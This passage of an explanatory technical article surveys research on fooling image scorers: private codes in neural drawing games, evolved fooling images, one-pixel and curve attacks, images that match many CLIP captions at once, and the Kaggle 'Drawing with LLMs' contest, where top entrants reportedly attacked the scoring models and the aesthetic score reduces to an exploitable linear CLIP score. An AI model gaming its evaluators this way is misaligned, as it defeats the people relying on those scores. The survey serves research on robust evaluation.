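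The perceptual loss made many drawings recognizable and barely reduced the networks' success rate in the game, although Mihai and Hare still found animals and birds hard to make out. They also tried the loss with one layer at a time. The drawings stayed unrecognizable with only the first or second layer, but had more structure with any of the later three. In the version of the game that used a different photograph of the same class, the success rate stayed between 81% and 83% whichever layer they used. The success rate was therefore almost no indication of whether a person could recognize the drawings.

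A VGG16 trained on ordinary photographs relies heavily on texture, which a few black lines cannot reproduce. Mihai and Hare therefore also tried a visual system trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet that gives the photographs the textures of paintings, which makes shape the more reliable clue. On photographs of 101 kinds of objects, the success rate fell slightly, from 78.5% to 77.1%, but the drawings followed the objects' outlines more closely.

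The difference was greater for photographs of faces, although both versions had near-perfect success rates (98.9% and 99.6%). The texture-based network's drawings all had a similar structure and varied mainly with the position of the head, while the shape-based network's drawings also showed hairstyles, glasses and headwear. Both networks had 20 lines, so the improvement came from the visual system that judged the drawings.

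However, drawings that resemble something familiar can still carry a code that people can't read. In another run with faces, Mihai and Hare rewarded every drawing for looking like the same picture of a dog. The receiver still picked the right face 69.2% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they cut the weight of this reward to a hundredth.

### Fewer lines, same success

Mihai and Hare also varied the number of lines. These runs appear to include the perceptual loss, since their results for 20 lines match the earlier ones.

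| Lines | Adjustable numbers | Original game | Ten classes, different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 40 | 69.5% | 80.9% |
| 20 | 80 | 69.6% | 81.1% |
| 30 | 120 | 71.1% | No run |
| 40 | 160 | 70.0% | No run |
| 50 | 200 | 69.2% | No run |

The networks communicated as well with five lines as with 50, but Mihai and Hare thought the drawings with more lines looked more like their subjects. Allowing fewer lines therefore made the drawings less legible without making the networks' code less effective, which is the opposite of what a remedy should do.

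A single line is enough for such a code to work most of the time. Suppose the receiver can distinguish 25 positions for each end of the line. That allows 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 different lines. If the networks spread photographs evenly over these lines, and the receiver guesses when several photographs share a line, it will pick the right photograph out of 100 about 85% of the time. A limit on strokes or shapes that still leaves room for a drawing therefore can't rule out this kind of code.

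The networks' capacity seems to matter more than the number of lines. On the photographs of 101 kinds of objects, Mihai and Hare kept the 20 lines but widened the learned layers of both networks, and success in the game with a different photograph rose from 50.5% to 65.0%.

Mihai and Hare also replaced the lines with points. With ten points, the receiver was right 75% of the time in the original game, though the points meant nothing to people. With 100 points, success fell to 66%, but outlines began to appear. Ten points have 20 adjustable numbers, the same as five lines, yet Mihai and Hare thought that five lines already captured something of an object's overall shape. The five-line drawings came from a different variant of the game, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that legibility depends on the kind of shape as well as the number of adjustable numbers.

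### People in the receiver's place

Mihai and Hare then asked people to play as the receiver. Six people each saw 30 drawings from each of five trained senders and picked one of ten photographs for every drawing, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Six others did the same but learned the right answer after each choice.

| Drawings | Receiver network | People | People told the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
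| Original game, 20 lines, game loss alone | 100% | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Original game, 20 lines, perceptual loss | 93.3% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| Original game, 50 lines, perceptual loss | 100% | 37.2% | 42.8% |
| Different photograph, 20 lines, perceptual loss | 83.3% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Different photograph, 50 lines, perceptual loss | 90.0% | 38.9% | 41.7% |

On the drawings made with the game loss alone, the receiver network made no mistakes, but people did no better than guessing. Feedback raised their correct answers from 15 out of 180 to 25, still close to chance. Mihai and Hare note that 30 rounds may be too few for a person to learn the code.

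People sometimes picked the wrong photograph but the right kind of object. Counting those picks as correct, they scored 55.6% in the original game with the perceptual loss and 15% with the game loss alone. Ten random photographs from ten classes contain about 1.9 of the right class on average, so guessing would score about 19%. The drawings made with the game loss alone therefore didn't help people identify the class either.

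The perceptual loss made the drawings partly legible, but most answers were still wrong. Using 50 lines instead of 20 helped people in the game with a different photograph but made little difference in the original game. The study had few participants and used drawings from only one training run per setting, so small differences are weak evidence.

### The same game with CLIP as the visual system

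In a follow-up, *Shared Visual Representations of Drawing for Communication*, Mihai and Hare (2021) replaced VGG16 with the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, again frozen. They kept the 20 lines and compared two additional losses. One was the perceptual loss, adapted to CLIP's layers. The other was CLIPDraw's loss, computed on four distorted copies of the drawing, with the photograph in place of the caption. They also used CLIPDraw's loss with VGG16 as the encoder.

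Six people again chose from ten photographs. The same CLIP ViT-B/32 model classified each drawing by comparing it with texts such as "a drawing of a horse". Mihai's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Visual Communication* (2022), also reports how often the receiver network picked the right photograph out of 100.

| Encoder and added loss | Receiver network | People, right photograph | People, right class | CLIP, right class |
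|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, none | 75.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| VGG16, perceptual | 72.1% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| VGG16, CLIPDraw-style | 51.8% | 34.0% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP, none | 69.8% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP, perceptual | 63.4% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP, CLIPDraw-style | 61.1% | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

The most legible drawings came from CLIP's encoder with the CLIPDraw-style loss. With CLIP, the added losses lowered game success by 6 to 9 percentage points. With VGG16, the perceptual loss lowered it by less than 4 points, but the CLIPDraw-style loss lowered it by 24.

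The last two columns show how much CLIP's accuracy can differ from people's on drawings made of 20 lines. CLIP correctly classified only 24% of the drawings made with VGG16 and the perceptual loss, although people chose the right class more than half of the time. For the drawings made with CLIP's own encoder and the same loss, CLIP was right 96.4% of the time and people 63.3%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because people had to find a matching photograph instead of choosing a name. The tasks were the same for both CLIP-based losses, though, so those results can be compared with each other. People did 20 points better with the CLIPDraw-style loss, while CLIP's accuracy hardly changed.

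Later work has nevertheless used CLIP as a substitute for human readers. In *Emergent Communication in Interactive Sketch Question Answering*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had one network sketch a photograph so that another could answer a question about it. They limited the number of black pixels instead of the number of strokes. To keep the sketches legible, they trained the first network to make sketches whose CLIP features matched those of a sketch from an existing program. They then used the same comparison to measure interpretability, so the measure was not independent of the training. They also asked people to evaluate the sketches, and reported "decent human interpretability".

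### A receiver that adapts and a scorer that stays fixed

The drawing game proves that 80 numbers can carry a private code, but not that they are enough to exploit CLIP. The receiver learns to interpret whatever lines the sender draws, so almost any consistent system will work. CLIP stays fixed during optimization, so a meaningless drawing can exploit it only if CLIP's encoder already maps that drawing to a vector close to the caption's.

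The follow-up contains evidence for this distinction. When Mihai and Hare trained the networks on CLIP's encoder with the game loss alone, the receiver still picked the right photograph out of 100 in 69.8% of games, so information about the photograph passed through CLIP's frozen encoder. But when CLIP compared those drawings with the names of the ten classes, it chose the right class only 9.4% of the time, about as often as guessing. The drawings were illegible, but they did not exploit the CLIP score. Nobody had tried to make them score well, though, so the result does not show that a search for exploits would fail.

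*Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compared letting both networks adapt with letting only the receiver adapt. The sender, which had first learned to draw from human sketches, drew five strokes at a time. After each set, the receiver chose one of three photographs or waited for more strokes. When both networks adapted, they succeeded 98.1% of the time on familiar photographs, using about 5 strokes. When only the receiver adapted, they succeeded 99.6% of the time but needed about 12 strokes.

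The pair that had adapted together needed about 19 strokes for new kinds of objects and was right only 39.4% of the time. The very short drawings thus depended on the two networks having trained on those kinds of objects. They were not entirely arbitrary, since rabbit drawings came to emphasize the long ears and giraffe drawings the neck. Qiu and colleagues did not test the reverse case, a frozen receiver with a sender that adapts, which would be closer to optimizing against CLIP.

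A private code also works poorly with a receiver that didn't help create it. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained separate groups of networks to communicate with 20 lines, then paired senders with receivers from other groups. When each sender had trained with only one receiver, receivers from other groups picked the right image out of ten 22.9% of the time for handwritten digits and 15.7% for small color photographs, compared with about 95% and 60% within the original pairs. A held-out scorer would therefore detect most codes of this kind.

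Networks trained in larger groups communicated better with networks from other groups, which they had never trained with. Success between groups rose to 89.8% for digits with 256 networks per group, and to 46.0% for photographs with 64. Larger groups also did better when Kim changed the number of lines to 10 or 30. Their drawings were closer to reference sketches made purely to resemble the images, but remained "highly abstract to the human eye".

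Mihai and Hare briefly remark in the follow-up that maximizing the cosine between the encoder's vectors for the drawing and the photograph made the two look alike only when they also applied the random changes of perspective and crops. This result carries over most directly to a fixed scorer. It is close to the experiment missing from the CLIPDraw paper, a tight stroke budget without augmentation. Without augmentation, 20 lines of fixed width were not enough to make the drawings legible. But the networks were also training on the game, and Mihai and Hare gave no similarity scores for these drawings, so they may have been either exploits or failed drawings.

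## Classifiers fooled by evolved patterns, single pixels and simple curves

The drawing game did not settle whether a search against a fixed scorer can find simple images that score high but mean nothing to people. Years before CLIP, researchers had run such searches against image classifiers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories and gives each one a confidence, and the confidences add up to 100%. The search tries to raise the confidence for one category or change the classifier's choice, rather than match a caption.

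### Pixels and patterns evolved against the same classifiers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to raise the confidence of two classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The researchers had hoped the evolved images would be recognizable. They tried two ways of encoding the images.

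The direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number, so a digit image has 784 numbers and a 256 by 256 color image has 196,608. The images start as random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations.

In the indirect encoding, a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) calculates each pixel's color from its position, as in Earle and colleagues' experiment. A single mutation can change the whole image. If the network passes the horizontal position x through a bell curve such as e^(−x²), the left and right halves mirror each other, because x and −x give the same value. A sine wave makes a pattern repeat. Each network starts without hidden units and gains them over time, so the search tries simple patterns first.

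People had already used CPPNs to breed recognizable images on Picbreeder, and AlexNet's label for such an image was often related to the name its breeder had chosen. The CPPN images that fooled classifiers were not legible, however, so an orderly encoding is not enough to make a high score meaningful.

The search kept the best image so far for every category. At each step, it mutated one of these images and checked whether the result beat the record for any category.

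| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Both encodings fooled LeNet almost completely. With AlexNet, the CPPN images reached four times the median confidence of the directly encoded images after a quarter as many generations. A typical CPPN image scored about as high as a real photograph that AlexNet labels correctly, for which the median confidence is 86.7%.

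Meaningless pixel patterns can fool AlexNet, despite the low median for the direct encoding. Even with this encoding, evolution reached at least 99% confidence in 45 categories. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradients to adjust the pixels, they obtained mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. Evolution had failed to find most of these images when searching over 196,608 separate numbers.

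The orderly encoding therefore made exploits easier to find. This may be partly because the researchers averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops and mirror images of each picture, and a repeating pattern looks much the same in every crop, unlike random-looking noise. The result counts against the argument that a smaller or simpler search space must contain fewer exploits, at least when the optimizer is weak enough to need help from the encoding.

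### What people could recognize in the patterns

Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not name the category of most of the CPPN images without being told it. They did not survey anyone, but Zhou and Firestone later tested people on patterns of this kind.

People who know the label can often see why the classifier chose it. The starfish image combines the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, the baseball has red stitching on white, and the remote control is a grid of buttons. Evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a category from others, without assembling them into an object.

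Some images do resemble their category. The researchers' examples include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly. A fence and a keyboard are repeating patterns, which CPPNs draw easily, so an encoding may produce recognizable images mainly for subjects that suit it.

Many of the evolved images repeat one element. The researchers removed some of the copies by hand to test whether the repetition mattered, and AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. It would have risen if the network relied on the structure of whole objects, since real photographs rarely show the same part repeated many times. CLIPasso had a similar weakness when it used only CLIP's final layer, drawing whiskers without arranging them into a cat.

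The classifier was harder to fool on dogs and cats. ImageNet contains many breeds, and an image can score high confidence for "Japanese spaniel" only if it scores low for "Blenheim spaniel". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this competition makes fooling harder, or that the classifier learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on more images of them. Captions don't compete this way in a plain CLIP score, because the cosine for one caption doesn't fall when another fits better.

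### Other classifiers and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the images exploited quirks of one network by running them through others. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the CPPN images, but both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label as AlexNet for 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. A held-out scorer, especially one with a different architecture, would thus have caught most of the exploits.

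Using several classifiers during the search was less effective. The researchers evolved new images to score highly on the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, and the images for 231 of the 1,000 categories scored at least 90%. An image that passes a check by one held-out network may fail with another, and an optimizer with access to the check can learn to pass it.

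They also tried to make the classifiers harder to fool by retraining them with the evolved images as an extra category. For MNIST, they added 6,000 images, retrained the network, evolved new images against it, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. The networks' median confidence in the new images varied between rounds, dropping as low as 72.52%, but the last network's was 99.15%. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

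Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where adding 9,000 images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also rejected recognizable images in the same style, putting 45 of 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder in the "fooling" category. A scorer trained to reject exploits made of strokes could likewise reject good stroke drawings.

Their main explanation is that a classifier has to divide the whole space of possible images, while its training photographs fill only a tiny part of it. Images far from any photograph can therefore lie deep inside a category's region. A few flat shapes on a blank background are also far from most photographs, so simplifying an image doesn't bring it closer to the region where the classifier is reliable.

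### Changing one pixel

The tightest limit anyone has tried is a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for a change described by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new color. They used differential evolution, which combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps each new candidate that beats its parent. The search started with 400 candidates and ran for up to 100 rounds.

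Changing one pixel made three classifiers mislabel 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the images they had labeled correctly in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. The paper's higher figures, from 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a copy of the collection that also contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images.

Pushing an image into one chosen wrong category was much harder, working in 3.6% to 6.0% of attempts on the original CIFAR-10. This task is closer to raising a CLIP score for a given caption, because the search has to produce evidence for a specific target.

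On ImageNet, the one-pixel attack changed AlexNet's label for 16.04% of 150 photographs. The search only minimized confidence in the right category, and AlexNet's average confidence in the wrong label was 22.91%. Changing one pixel could therefore make AlexNet mislabel a large photograph, but usually not with high confidence.

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) cites later versions of the attack for high-resolution images and digital pathology, along with several methods for detecting the altered pixel.

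### Adding one to three curves

Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) drew curves on photographs in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, using an encoding very similar to CLIPDraw's. Each "adversarial scratch" is a single-color Bézier curve defined by 10 numbers: six for the coordinates of its three control points, one for how strongly it bends, and three for its color. A straight scratch needs only 7.

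Differential evolution adjusts these numbers. When the goal is a specific wrong category, the fitness score rises with confidence in that category and falls with confidence in the right one, which is weighted 50 times as heavily.

| Change to the photograph | Numbers | Photographs and aim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5 | CIFAR-10, chosen wrong category | 3.6% to 6.0% |
| 1 curve | 10 | CIFAR-10, chosen wrong category | 66.25% |
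| 2 curves | 20 | CIFAR-10, chosen wrong category | 86.5% |
| 3 curves | 30 | CIFAR-10, chosen wrong category | 92.06% |
| 1 pixel | 5 | ImageNet, any wrong category | 16.04% |
| 2 curves | 20 | ImageNet, any wrong category | 70% |
| 3 curves | 30 | ImageNet, any wrong category | 73% |

The two studies mostly attacked different networks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Jere and colleagues also compared the methods directly on a version of the VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One curve succeeded 75.79% of the time within 2,500 tries, while one pixel succeeded 5.63% of the time within 20,000. The curve takes only twice as many numbers to describe, but it covered about 3.8% of the image, compared with 0.1% for the pixel. The area a shape can change evidently matters more here than how many numbers describe it.

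On ImageNet, the search for a chosen wrong category had not succeeded after several hundred rounds, so Jere and colleagues accepted any wrong label instead. The paper's best-known figure, 98.77% success for a chosen category on ImageNet, comes from a less constrained attack. It uses four curves at fixed random places but sets the color of each pixel along them separately, and it allows values outside the range a screen can show. The curves cover 1.65% of the image, which in a 224 by 224 picture is about 828 pixels, or roughly 2,480 color values that the attack can adjust.

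The single-color scratches also bear on the argument that strokes are safe because they cannot form fine textures. JPEG compression removes much of an image's fine detail, and it defeated Gupta and colleagues' nearly blank canvases. But it restored no correct labels on the scratched ImageNet photographs at any of the four quality settings. A median filter, which erases thin lines by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, restored all of them. The classifier was responding to the lines themselves, and a plain line in one color was enough to fool it.

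Three scratches also misled Microsoft's online image captioning service. One scratched photograph of a passenger jet received a caption about people flying kites.

Both kinds of attack alter an existing photograph, whereas a stroke budget limits the whole image. The photograph supplies pixel values that the attacker didn't have to choose, from about 3,000 in CIFAR-10 to more than 150,000 in ImageNet. It may already lie close to the border between two categories, so the right small change can be enough to switch the label. In a drawing on a blank canvas, all the evidence for the subject has to come from the strokes. The attacks therefore show that classifiers can react strongly to one or two meaningless curves, but not that the same curves would score high on their own.

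### Tom White's prints

Tom White, an artist at Victoria University of Wellington, made whole images from a few shapes and optimized them against classifiers, using programs he calls Perception Engines. He compared the process to a "computational ouija board" because several networks push the drawing at the same time (Vincent, 2018).

The program randomly changes the placement and thickness of the strokes and the color of the ink, and uses several ImageNet classifiers to judge the result. White then prints the drawing with ink on paper, photographs the print and runs the photograph through the classifiers. Printing and photographing would disrupt a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, so a high score at this stage has to come from features that survive both steps.

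White tested the print of a tick further on one of the classifiers not used to make it. He ranked the print and all 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set by how strongly the classifier responded to them, and the print came first.

White compares this to cartooning, in which an artist removes incidental detail to amplify what remains. On that reading, the print is a successful drawing that shows a tick more clearly than a photograph does. But an exploit would also score above every real example, and agreement among classifiers cannot show which of the two the print is. Testing whether people recognize the subject could, but the student survey covered only four subjects. The paper gives no evidence of what people see in the other prints, which include the tick, a cello, an iron, a measuring cup and a blow dryer.

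For another print, White trained classifiers on more than a thousand pictures of human eyes and faces and used them to make an abstract drawing of an eye. Google's image recognition service, whose training data is not public, labeled the drawing "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash", among other things. So at least some of these simplified forms work on systems with unrelated training, which suggests they don't depend only on quirks of White's networks.

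Filters for sexual content are a less reassuring case. According to Artnome (2018), White ran the 20,000 screen prints in the Museum of Modern Art's collection in New York through such filters. Google's and Amazon's would block White's own abstract print *Mustard Dream* before any of them. Its printed shapes therefore exploit two commercial scorers, unless viewers also see a nude body in the print, in which case the filters have overrated a suggestive drawing.

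### How many numbers a small change needs

A formula for the effect of limiting the number of free values comes from Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They took images with n values and let an attacker change them only along d randomly chosen directions. In the simplest version, the attacker may change d randomly chosen pixel values and must leave the others alone. A limit ε sets how large the change may be. They found that the attacker's success depends on almost nothing but the product

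ε × (d/n)^(1/q)

The exponent depends on how ε limits the change. If ε is the most that any single value may change, q is 1, so success depends on ε × d/n. If ε limits the overall length of the change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, q is 2, so success depends on ε × √(d/n).

A simple model explains the formula. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. An attacker who may change every value by up to ε should raise those with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. This moves the total by

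ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If only d randomly chosen values can change, the sum has d terms instead of n, so the total moves d/n as far on average, and ε has to grow by a factor of n/d to make up for it. If ε instead limits the overall length of the change, the total can move by at most ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²). Keeping only d of the n terms shrinks the sum under the root to about d/n of its size, so ε has to grow by a factor of √(n/d).

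For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who controls only 1% of them must change each one 100 times as much as an attacker who controls them all, which makes the overall length of the change 10 times as large. If changing every value by one brightness level out of 255 is enough, changing 1% of them would take 100 levels each. A 16-stroke CLIPasso sketch has 128 free numbers. For 128 values, the same calculation gives 1,176 levels each, which is more than the 255 available.

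Neural networks are far more complicated than this model, but the formula matched experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Godfrey and colleagues attacked ResNet50, a common classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier became substantially less vulnerable only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, in one of its collections, raising the image resolution from 64 to 400 cut the average squared change per value needed to produce any wrong label by a factor of about 15. The change needed to produce a chosen wrong label fell by a factor of about 26. Larger images thus make it easier to steer a classifier to a particular answer with changes too small to notice.

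At first sight, these results favor stroke budgets, because a drawing has so few free numbers. But a drawing on a blank canvas falls outside their setting for several reasons:

- The formula concerns small changes to an existing photograph. A black stroke on white paper changes every pixel it covers by the full 255 levels, and 16 strokes can cover thousands of pixels. Near a photograph, a network behaves roughly like the simple model, but there is no reason to expect this over such large changes.
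- The attacker's directions are fixed, but strokes move. Halfway between a picture with a stroke on the left and one with a stroke on the right, a mixture of pixel values shows two faint strokes, while a drawing program shows one stroke in the middle. The 128 numbers of a sketch therefore do not correspond to 128 fixed directions.
- The directions are random. Godfrey and colleagues note that an attacker can do better by choosing them carefully, which is what the one-pixel and scratch attacks do when they search for the best position.

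The theory also counts any wrong label as a success, while an exploit in a drawing program has to reach a high score for one particular caption. The theory gives a good reason to expect small, hidden changes to be less effective when an attacker controls only a few numbers, but it can't predict whether 16 visible strokes can exploit CLIP.

### One image for many captions

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, by Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, brings this line of research to CLIP. They looked for a single image that matches many unrelated captions at once. For captions c₁ to cₙ, the search maximizes the lowest of the scores:

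min [cos(v, c₁), cos(v, c₂), …, cos(v, cₙ)]

where v is the image's vector. Using the lowest score instead of the average keeps the search from doing well on a few captions and ignoring the rest.

In one test, the captions were the titles and artists of ten famous works of art, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The researchers made one image by adjusting all the pixels with gradients and another by making limited changes to an existing photograph. They made a third by using CMA-ES to search for an input to Stable Diffusion's decoder, which turns a compressed description into pixels.

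| Image | Free numbers | CLIP scores for the ten titles |
|---|---|---|
| The real artworks, each with its own title | None | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Pixels adjusted from random noise | 338,688 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Existing photograph with limited changes | 338,688 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Decoder input found by CMA-ES | 7,056 | 0.32 to 0.38 |

Cutting the free numbers by a factor of 48 lowered the scores considerably. The restriction seems to have helped but not stopped the exploit, since the decoder image still matched or beat the real artworks on their own titles. The lower scores may also reflect the search method, which did not use gradients.

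In a test with smaller images, the search targeted 25 ImageNet categories. The decoder input had 3,136 numbers, comparable to the 2,816 to 3,840 for CLIPDraw's 256 curves. The resulting image scored higher than 97.9% of the real photographs in those categories, each compared under its own category name. It also outscored an average of 74% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted categories.

No picture can legibly show 25 unrelated subjects in this way, so a few thousand free numbers leave plenty of room for exploits if they control the wrong things. The decoder uses four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the search can adjust every small area of the image separately. Curves spread the same number of values over long shapes. This supports the view that an encoding's safety depends on what its numbers control, although CLIPDraw's 256 curves also produced nonsense without augmentation.

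The researchers attribute the weakness to a gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. Training leaves them in different regions, so even a photograph that matches its caption well reaches a cosine of only about 0.3. An unnatural image's vector can lie outside the region that photographs occupy and closer to many captions at once.

To test this explanation, they shifted the two groups of vectors toward each other by a fixed amount. Their existing images then scored higher than only 1% to 3% of the real photographs, but new images optimized against the altered scorer scored higher than 39% to 63%. The shift reduced the problem, but optimization could still partly overcome it.

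Images made by changing a photograph also outscored real ones on the newer models BLIP and SigLIP. Freiberger and colleagues found that covering or cropping parts of their images weakened the effect, because the evidence for every caption was spread over the whole picture. They didn't score random crops in any of their searches, so the results don't show how well the decoder encoding would have done with augmentation.

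### Recognizable images with more free numbers

An image encoding may not need a limit on its free numbers to give good results with CLIP. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used an encoding with more numbers than pixels, which should give worse results than pixels do if such a limit were necessary. With CLIP as the scorer and no image generator, they obtained pictures that they consider natural and easy to interpret.

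They describe an image as a stack of layers with different resolutions. The coarsest layer is a single color, the next are small grids of colors, and the finest has a value for every pixel. The program enlarges all the layers to full size and adds them up:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄)

Pᵣ is an enlarged r-by-r grid of colors, and tanh keeps the result within the range a screen can show. The finest layer alone has 150,528 numbers. A stack of every resolution from 1 to 224 has about 11.3 million, 75 times as many as a pixel encoding.

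The layers can still produce any image that pixels can, since the finest layer alone could produce it, but they change the path that the optimizer takes. Suppose the score would rise if a large area became slightly redder. In a pixel encoding, each pixel changes according to its own tiny effect on the score. In the layered encoding, one coarse value controls the whole area, and its gradient adds up the effects of all the pixels in it, so the area changes quickly. For a fine pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, these effects cancel out within each coarse cell. The optimizer therefore makes broad changes first and fine ones slowly, and it stops after 100 steps.

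Stroke encodings also favor broad changes, but they do it by making most fine patterns impossible. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* suggests that making such patterns slow to reach can be enough, at least over a short run.

Fort and Whitaker write that the layers work together with random distortions of the picture and that neither is sufficient alone. At each step, the program scores 32 copies of the picture, shifted at random by up to 56 pixels and covered with random noise. In the first of three pictures in the paper, plain pixels gave noise-like patterns. In the second, pixels with distortions and three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherence, much like the textures that Frans and colleagues got from pixels with augmentation. In the third, adding the layers produced a coherent picture.

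The comparison is small, and the researchers judged the pictures themselves, without a survey. They also used a negative prompt, "Optical Character Recognition", to keep CLIP from rewarding written words, a shortcut the layers did not remove. Picture quality still varied between runs and captions. Using three CLIP models instead of one improved it only marginally, but Fort and Whitaker found that some models gave particularly poor pictures for no obvious reason.

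## The Kaggle contest "Drawing with LLMs": vector images under 10,000 bytes

In 2025, the machine learning contest site Kaggle ran a contest called "Drawing with LLMs" (large language models). Each entry was a program that turned a caption into an SVG, a text file that describes an image as a list of shapes. No file could exceed 10,000 bytes. This limit works like a stroke budget, and the contest tested it unusually hard because entrants competed for the highest score and could study how the organizers calculated it. According to the entrant who finished fourth, the other four of the top five attacked the scoring models.

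### The task and its limits

*Generating SVG Images from Text Descriptions*, by the participant pranavAL, describes 500 captions for everyday objects and scenes in about a dozen categories, including landscapes, abstract art and fashion. Captions averaged 50 characters and could have up to 200.

*Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*, by Ansah, another participant, lists the rules. A file could use only shapes and attributes from an approved list, with no CSS styles, pixel data or outside sources. The program had to return each drawing within five minutes and finish all of them within nine hours. If the nine hours covered all 500 captions, that left an average of about 65 seconds per drawing. CLIPDraw takes about that long, while CLIPasso takes six minutes.

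Despite its name, the contest did not require a language model to write the drawing. *Text2svg Demo App*, Xiong's project built around the contest, compares three approaches. The first asks the language model Phi-4 for SVG code directly. The second generates a picture with Stable Diffusion and traces its outlines with vtracer, whose settings for merging colors, dropping specks and rounding coordinates help shorten the file. The third passes the generated picture to StarVector, a model that converts images to SVG, but StarVector often returned blank files.

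### How the contest scored a drawing

The organizers apparently changed the metric during the contest. pranavAL describes the metric as the cosine similarity between the caption and the image, measured with SigLIP, which is very similar to a CLIP score. *Text-to-SVG Genie*, by Harsh-BH, describes a more elaborate metric that matches the contest's published scoring code. That code renders each SVG at 384 by 384 pixels and calculates three numbers.

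The question score, q, comes from PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images. The model receives multiple-choice questions, such as which shape is present, and q is the average probability it gives to the right answer. Guessing earns 0.5 on a question with two options and 0.25 on one with four, so even a blank image scores above zero.

The aesthetic score, a, is a predicted rating of how attractive the image is, divided by 10.

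The text factor, t, penalizes writing. The program tells PaliGemma to read any text in the image and counts the characters in its answer, n:

t = min(1, e^(4 − n))

A drawing can contain up to four characters, such as the word "coat", without a penalty. Five characters reduce the score to 37% of its value, six to 14% and ten to 0.25%. If PaliGemma read a whole 50-character caption in the image, the score would be close to zero.

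The final score is

score = t × 1.25 × q × a / (0.25 × q + a)

The part after t is a weighted harmonic mean, which gives q a weight of 0.8 and a a weight of 0.2. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. For example, a drawing without text that gets q = 0.8 and a = 0.5 scores

1.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714

The table uses invented values to show how different exploits would change that score.

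| Drawing | q | a | Characters read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exploit | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.714 |
| Raised aesthetic score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Hidden text that helps with the questions | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.805 |
| Both exploits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.887 |
| Hidden text that PaliGemma partly reads out | 0.95 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.109 |

Although the aesthetic score a has a weight of only 0.2, a small increase in a can raise the final score more than an equal increase in q. This happens when q is more than twice a. When q is twice a, the two increases have the same effect. An entrant whose drawings already led to correct answers on most questions therefore had a good reason to work on a.

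### The aesthetic score as a CLIP score

The aesthetic predictor rates an image using the 768 numbers that CLIP L/14 produces for it. It scales these numbers to a vector of length 1, then passes them through five small layers.

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which lets them represent complicated relationships. This predictor has none. Between its layers there is only dropout, which randomly switches off values during training and does nothing during scoring. Five linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so for an image vector v of length 1,

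a = (w · v + b) / 10 = (‖w‖ × cos(v, w) + b) / 10

Here w is a fixed list of 768 weights and b is a constant. The aesthetic score therefore rises with the cosine between the image's CLIP vector and w. It is a CLIP score in which w takes the place of the caption's vector, and an optimizer can exploit it in the same way.

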